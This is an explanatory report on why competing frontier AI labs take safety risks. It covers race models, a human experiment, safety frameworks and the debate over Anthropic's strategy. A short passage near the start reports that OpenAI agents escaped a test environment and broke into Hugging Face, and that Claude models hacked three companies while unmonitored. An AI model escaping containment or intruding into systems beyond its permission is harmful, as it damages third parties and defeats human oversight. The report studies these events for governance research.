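# Organisational and social factors in preventing unsafe AI development at competing labs

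## What the problem is and who studies it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far. As of December 2026 there are only a handful. They build similar systems and compete for many of the same customers, and some of the people doing the work think it is dangerous. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that researchers saw the leading companies racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety measures fell behind. Researchers who study organisational and social factors ask why a company would go ahead under those conditions, and which arrangements inside and around it could make it hold back.

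Most safety research is about technical alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers intend. The separate, organisational question is whether a developer will use the safety methods it has, and wait when it lacks them.

Suppose that a lab's evaluation team tests a new model nine days before release and finds that it can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. The team sends its report to the head of safety, whose job is to advise. The head of product owns the launch date and has no duty to read such reports. The chief executive assumes that anything serious would have come up by now, and the board next meets in a month. The lab has no rule naming a person who may hold the model back, so nobody does, and it goes out on schedule. A written rule giving one named person the power to delay the launch might have prevented this, which a better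 test would not have done.

### What counts as unsafe development

Unsafe development means training, using internally or releasing a system without being able to show that its risks are acceptable. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a company that had no good grounds for thinking a model safe developed it unsafely, even if the model later does no harm.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set a similar two-part test in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They call development responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm, given its possible severity, and accept the quality of the evidence behind the risk estimate. They concede that responsibility comes in degrees but treat it as yes-or-no for convenience. Neither definition specifies how much risk is tolerable, and labs, governments and the public can disagree about that in good faith.

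The definition also covers internal deployment, a lab's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public can use it. Two cases in 2026 showed why it has to, since a policy that took effect only at public release would not have covered them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test. In separate tests, Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public versions.

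Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told reporters in September that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He thought the missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, but did not link them to any particular incident.

### Why knowing how is not enough

Safety work takes a company time and money. According to Askell and colleagues, the main costs are testing, research into social effects, delayed releases, and profitable projects abandoned because they fail a safety check. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies a reason to accept these costs, but all three pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators have trouble measuring its safety. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so it has little financial reason to take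 the full damage of a catastrophe into account.

Part of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Economists call this an externality. If a car's brakes fail, for example, a pedestrian may be hurt as well as the driver. A company that bears only part of the harm it may cause will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

Competition makes the problem worse. If one lab cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, so each has a reason to cut its own. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back, though all would be better off if all held back. A lab's leaders can understand this and still be unable to solve it alone.

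Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have made failures expensive for the firms that cause them. This comparison is hopeful because people built those institutions and could build similar ones for AI. Askell and colleagues admit that their argument has a weakness, which is that it assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many markets the second company does better because it can learn from the leader's mistakes and spend less on research, so companies in those markets have less reason to cut corners on safety.

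Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same, could make an early lead worth much more. The first lab to achieve it might pull away from the others before any customer, court or regulator had time to react. Chan was the lead author of a September 2026 paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. According to Gioino, the co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, so the warning came partly from inside two of the competing companies.

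The labs' main response so far has been the frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab must have stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

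Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund regretted the change but agreed that the collective action problem is real.

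### The frontier labs in December 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's second-highest scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, had 59, so the company would have been third instead of first if it had held Fable 5.2 back for more safety work.

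These three are ahead of Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI, which merged with the rocket maker SpaceX) and several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of the Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in October the strongest model from these labs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models with released weights trailed by 26 points. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks in June and found that open models lagged by an average of just under five months.

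The labs' ranking changes quickly. In early September Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI as well as the two leaders. By November Google's newest model had taken first place, but Fable 5.2 then passed it. Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in between, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable, but new models were coming out fast enough to unsettle any ranking. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

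Users notice smaller differences between models than the tests measure. On Arena, a site where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's models held the top three places in the last full week of November, and no OpenAI model was in the overall top ten. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists a gap of only 26 points between first place and tenth. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54 times in 100. Arena measures taste more than ability, and a model can please voters without being more capable or more dangerous than its rivals.

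Both rankings leave out unreleased models, so a lab's true lead may be larger or smaller than it appears to outsiders.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

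OpenAI is still privately held. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its commercial arm and held an interest worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November. Google and Meta develop their models inside large listed companies, and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, went public this year.

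Some investors fund more than one competing lab. In February Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion, and both have also invested in Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once.

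Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so they give the two companies no formal say over whether it slows down, but its contracts with them may still discourage it from doing so. Lichtenberg put Anthropic's minimum commitments at about $121 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, for computing it must pay for even if it doesn't use it. A company with bills that large has a strong reason to keep releasing models, regardless of who sits on its board.

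### Who studies the problem

The research began well before most of the competing labs existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain ground by skimping on precautions. All three researchers belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University or published through it. Research groups on the politics of AI followed at Yale in 2016 and at Oxford in 2017, and in 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI as their successor.

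In 2019 Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, moved from studying imaginary teams to real companies and asked what would help them cooperate. Researchers had little to observe for some years after that. Since 2023 they have been able to compare published frameworks, and later the laws that drew on them, such as California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Since the incidents of 2026, they have also had failures to examine.

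GovAI has stayed closer to the subject than any other institute. It left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Its researchers study how developers can make responsible decisions, how governments can regulate them, what international coordination can achieve, and how access to computing power affects the outcome.

GovAI says that most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and that it does not accept donations from for-profit organisations. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reports that by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

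GovAI refuses company money but still has ties to AI companies. Dafoe took a senior post at Google's AI lab DeepMind while still chairing GovAI's advisory board. To handle such double roles, the institute required people with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to withdraw from affected decisions. Former GovAI researchers work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people listed as members of GovAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were directors of OpenAI until November 2023.

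The funders also have links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, led the writing of Anthropic's current framework. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among Anthropic's investors.

GovAI's staff have criticised the labs despite these connections. Chan said publicly that outsiders "can't trust them completely" on the safety of their models, and Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would be assessing its own work under its new policy. Still, their overall view of that policy went from rather negative to more positive as they studied it, and the connections are relevant to how much weight that view deserves.

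Related work goes on at the RAND Corporation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Other groups, including METR and SaferAI, test models or grade labs from outside. The field is small, and some people have roles at more than one institute. GovAI's board has drawn members from RAND and from the Washington, Oxford and Cambridge centres, and its affiliates include the head of research at SaferAI and the director of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. When several of these institutes agree, they may not have reached their views independently.

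## Estimating how strongly competition pushes labs to take risks

Competitive pressure is the gain a lab expects from moving faster than its rivals, weighed against the care it gives up to do so. Economists and game theorists have studied it with mathematical models and, more recently, with an experiment in which volunteers played rival companies. This work helps identify which features of an industry make the pressure strong or weak, but it doesn't provide a figure for the real industry.

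### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses only its safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

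The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, which is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with safety 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is its enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from the prospect of commercial loss as well as from hatred. A company that would go bankrupt if its rival won has high enmity, even if the two staffs are friends.

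Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If two teams have enmity 1, µ = 1 and safety 0.8, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. In the half of races it would have won anyway, success is now 0.01 less likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has a reason to lower its safety.

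The gain and the loss are equal only when both teams have lowered their safety to 0.5. At that point, the chance of disaster is 50%, and neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and µ reflects how much their skill differs. Five teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2, because each would win only one race in five anyway and so has little to lose by cutting precautions. Two teams choose complete safety if e = 0.5 and µ = 1, or if e = 1 and µ = 2. When µ is high, skill differs so much that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

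The result depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose safety 0.5, the second team could win with safety just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to none. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the second team can no longer overtake it. Two equally capable teams take no precautions. A larger lead lets the leader take more, which is part of the argument for having a careful lab in the lead.

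The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on µ. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

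Today's labs can test each other's released models, so they know far more about their rivals than the ignorant teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model do. The top three labs are also close together. In that model, this combination is dangerous. This does not mean labs should be more secretive, because secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. They preferred lowering enmity through shared projects, merging teams, and steering research towards methods where taking risks gains little.

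These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry. The model also subtracts safety from capability as if both had the same unit, and there is no known way to convert a month of testing into that unit.

### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put volunteers into a simpler race and watched what they chose. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned income each round:

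| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The figures come from splitting 4 units between the players in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 from a Safe player's share for precautions. A player therefore gets more in any single round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does.

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average and players could not plan for the last round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

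Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, fixed in advance, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players who finished behind kept their income from the rounds.

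To see when safety can last, take two people who each make the same choice in all nine rounds, and call the maximum risk p:

- If both play Safe, each expects 9 × 1.0 plus half the prize, or 59. A player who switched to Unsafe would win outright and get 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6, but would keep it only with probability 1 − p. Switching stops paying once p is above about 0.515.
- If both play Unsafe, each expects 68 × (1 − p). A player who switched to Safe would lose the race and collect 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 with no risk. Staying Unsafe is better as long as p is below about 0.921.

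When p is between 0.515 and 0.921, both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. Both players would be better off with mutual safety at any p above about 0.13, so they face a collective action problem between 0.13 and 0.515.

These thresholds apply only to players who never change their choice. Once players can react, always playing Safe is not stable at any risk level in the experiment. A rival can play Unsafe in the first round, then Safe in every later round, and win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback. At that maximum risk, the stable strategy among those Fernández Domingos and Han considered is to start Safe and then copy the rival.

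The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, 44% of them from South Africa. They planned two versions, with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and added a third with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing the early results.

Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would. Contrary to their other prediction, participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict who chose Unsafe. Participants may have chosen Unsafe less often at the two higher risks because of the danger, but the 10% group played at a different time and had a much larger share of South Africans, which could also explain the difference.

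The mathematical model of how strategies spread through a population predicted behaviour poorly at the highest maximum risk. At its main setting, it predicted about 98% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and about 2% at 90%, but how often people played Unsafe barely changed. A regulator who relied on such a model to choose a penalty could badly overestimate the effect of raising it.

The finding in the title came from a later search through the data. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant who was one step further behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored each person's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind had lower estimated odds of choosing it again. Together, these results are weak evidence that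 fear of falling behind, though a plausible motive, led participants to choose Unsafe.

The evidence that participants copied their rivals is stronger. If a participant had just played Safe and the rival Unsafe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by a factor of about 1.8. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this association may not be causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. If companies react the same way, one lab's visible shortcut could spread to the others even if none of them likes risk.

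In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%.

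The models reacted differently to falling behind. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's executive as a risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last, probably because its risky choices had put it in the lead.

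Pham and colleagues also tested whether one model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The repetition is weak evidence about companies, but it is a useful warning against replacing people with language models in studies of this kind.

### How the number of competitors changes the pressure

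Volunteers always faced a single rival, so the experiment cannot show the effect of adding a third or fourth company. Pham and colleagues found no steady trend when they raised the number of language models from three to five, but the income per round also changed with the number of models. The main evidence on how the number of competitors affects risk-taking is still theoretical.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

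When more than a critical number of firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could be one reason some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They might sincerely prefer a slower race but see no benefit in leaving it.

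The critical number also matters for limits on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also let them do more safety work and so lower the risk of catastrophe, but when there are many, it raises that risk. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many competitors but increase it in one with few.

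Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, changed one part of this set-up by having each new lab bring its own computing power instead of taking part of a fixed pool. Gan started from a scenario in which three labs each put half their computing power into making models more capable, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and chose the other settings to make that behaviour an equilibrium. With two labs, the share of computing power each puts into capability falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four, the share rises to 95%, the highest the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81%.

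This happens for two reasons. An extra lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and it reduces each lab's share of the total danger. Gan calculated these figures by assuming that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

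The models give effects in the same direction, which is some reason to expect a merger between close rivals to reduce the pressure to take risks. They are weaker evidence on the size of the effect, because Gan assumed the 50% and 75% figures rather than measuring them.

### Where the assumptions may fail

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the experiment, one winner takes the whole prize. Few software markets are that extreme. Gan's model can represent less extreme markets by changing how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. In the main version, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. If a lead matters half as much, the share of computing power that the three labs put into capabilities falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. The value of a lead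 is therefore one of the most important things to estimate, but Gan had no data for it.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why a lead might last: user data improves the next model, AI speeds up a lab's own programming, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent knows their habits. In the paper's model, two firms choose whether to release at once or test first. A strong first-mover advantage leads both to release too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and a firm that waits will then have given up market share for nothing.

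Choi and colleagues also found that competition can make firms too slow. If private testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release and reveal whether the technology is safe. In their model, firms rush to release when the probability that a system is unsafe is low. As that probability rises, they start waiting for each other, and eventually neither releases, even if the two cooperate. A delayed launch is therefore not reliable evidence that a lab has become more careful, because the lab may be waiting to learn from a rival's customers whether the technology is safe.

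Another assumption of the experiment is that safety always reduces speed and income. But real customers also pay for reliability, so some safety work pays for itself. A hospital that finds an AI system inventing test results, for example, will cancel the contract. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) adds this possibility to a similar race, in which outsiders may discover that a firm has ignored safety and its product then earns nothing in that round.

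With the experiment's payoffs, playing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 2.4 a round, while playing Safe earns 1.0. Unsafe becomes the worse choice within the round if outsiders expose it more than about 58% of the time. That is a high rate to achieve, and buyers notice frequent small errors much sooner than a rare ability to help build a weapon, so commercial pressure probably favours reliability over protection against catastrophe.

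Exposure does not stop the firm from winning the final prize in this model, so its effect depends on the length of the race. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the income to be shared each round at 4. The prize is worth 100 a round over 100 rounds, far more than the income from customers, but only 0.01 a round over a million rounds, where that income matters far more. A lab that expects to reach a decisive breakthrough within two years has less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects to sell similar products for decades.

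The models also differ in who is harmed. In the experiment, the harm fell only on the risk-taker. A real catastrophe would also hit rivals and the public, so the experiment probably understates the temptation to take risks. On the other hand, its players had only a few pounds at stake and no staff, customers or regulators to answer to.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone from racing, however large it is. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for a company and has a 10% chance of happening whichever company goes first. The company's expected loss is 100 whether it races or waits, so its choice depends only on the prize for going first.

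Tan's argument assumes that the risk is the same whether or not a lab holds back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster also harms everyone, but teams usually keep some precautions because a careful winner makes disaster less likely. Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which firms can hold back together if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. A real lab's incentive to hold back therefore depends on how much its own restraint would lower the total risk. That reduction may be very small if two equally capable rivals would release the same kind of system a month later.

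### What to estimate for a real industry

In a rough calculation, three evenly matched labs compete for a prize worth $900 billion and the losers get nothing, so each lab's expected winnings are $300 billion. With Gan's setting for the value of a lead, a lab that skips a month of testing raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to 35.0%, which is worth about $15 billion. If the lab would lose everything in a catastrophe, it breaks even when skipping the month raises the chance of one by just under 5 percentage points. If each lab also has a $300 billion business that it keeps whoever wins, it has more to lose, and the break-even point falls to about 2.5 percentage points. Either figure is far more risk than the public would be likely to accept to save one month.

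Someone assessing the real industry would replace these invented numbers with estimates of the following:

- How much a lead is worth, and for how long. Past releases can show whether the first lab to offer a new ability kept the customers it gained. They are a poor guide if recursive self-improvement begins.
- What the labs that come second or third would keep. A lab with steady income and little debt can afford to lose a round. One that must win to pay its bills has high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.
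- How much time the safeguards take. This means the days they add to a release, after subtracting work that customers would have demanded anyway.
- How much danger the lab adds by skipping them. This is the hardest figure to estimate, and a range is more honest than a single number. It should count only the danger that would not have come from a rival anyway.
- How much of the damage the lab would pay for, given its assets, its insurance and the law.
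- How many labs are close enough to overtake the leader, including any with strong unreleased models.
- How likely outsiders are to discover a shortcut, and how many sales the lab would then lose.
- How labs react to each other. If a lab's testing periods shrink after a rival's launch, it may be copying its rival as the volunteers did.

Outsiders can use public rankings and sales figures to estimate how many labs are close rivals and how long their leads are. The time a lab spends on safeguards, and any cuts to that time after a rival's launch, are recorded mainly in its internal schedules, so an auditor needs access to those to measure the competitive pressure.

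## Deciding whether a cautious lab should compete at the frontier

People who think AI is dangerous can still have a reason to build it. If the technology is coming anyway, it may be better for a careful company to be among those making it. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start a company on that idea. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic held that leading on safety took advanced models as well as papers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls the strategy a "race to the top". The case for it has five premises:

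1. Other companies will build the technology whether or not this lab does.
2. This lab is more careful than they are.
3. A leading position lets it raise safety standards at other companies.
4. That benefit outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.
5. It would stop if the work became too dangerous.

### Others will build it anyway

According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its own Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models that February. If Chinese labs would have progressed as quickly without Anthropic, its absence would have delayed this ability by eight months at most. But Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, thinks the company sped up Chinese labs through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, their progress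 is weaker evidence that they would have reached this ability alone.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that technologies are less inevitable than people think. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it. Many of Grace's examples involve a law or a regulator, so they support the case for restraint by a whole society better than the case for withdrawal by one company.

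Grace also questions whether a rival's building is a good reason to build. In one of her games, building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 and nobody takes anything. One player's expected results are:

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
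| Build | −1 | −6 |

At a 50% risk of disaster, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. With the same payoffs, building is always better if the risk is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. These results assume that losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. If the penalty for losing were less than 2 units instead of 10, holding back would be better at a 50% risk even against a rival that builds. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on how bad a lab expects its rival's victory to be.

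Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, though he supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Only the first reason depends on what others do. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a newsletter on AI, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his position depends less than it seems on the premise that others will build AI anyway.

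### This lab is more careful than its rivals

Amodei's evidence is mainly a list of choices that cost Anthropic money. He published the list in October in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Mowshowitz reprinted most of it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate biology that competitors mention this in their sales pitches. The company also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, and it backed California's SB-53 when AI regulation was unpopular.

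Calvin also had a list, which included $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Most items on both lists concern only Anthropic, but the premise is about how it compares with its rivals.

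A lab can also be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September, said neither lab was acting responsibly, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, doubts that the company can judge the comparison fairly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he points out that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Employees are under the same pressure, because someone who took the job to do good will find it painful to consider that the work did harm.

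Zarkesh suggests that Anthropic might undervalue signals such as OpenAI's decision in November to publish its pretraining losses, which measure how well its base models predict text. Labs guard these figures closely, and OpenAI released its own with no assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, though he adds that OpenAI may expect a limit based on this measure to work in its favour. He worries that a habitually distrustful lab will find a reasonable objection to any such offer. The agreement would then fail, which would seem to confirm that the lab had to race.

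Zarkesh's argument means that Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals is poor evidence about them. The opinion may still be correct, since an incentive to believe something does not make it false, and someone who has quit also has reasons to think that quitting was right. A director could instead ask outsiders to compare the labs, and could write down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn more trust.

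Amodei's proposals would partly replace trust with checking. He wants the law to set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and to require embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Zarkesh expects that even with evaluators, there will be judgement calls where each lab has to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

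### Leading raises standards elsewhere

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that good practices spread through competition for staff, and sometimes for customers and press coverage. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

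If three engineers turn down the same lab and all mention its lack of outside testing, the lab's managers learn why they lost them. They can then adopt outside testing to recruit the next engineer, even if they care little about safety. This is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he calls the practice only "X". Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

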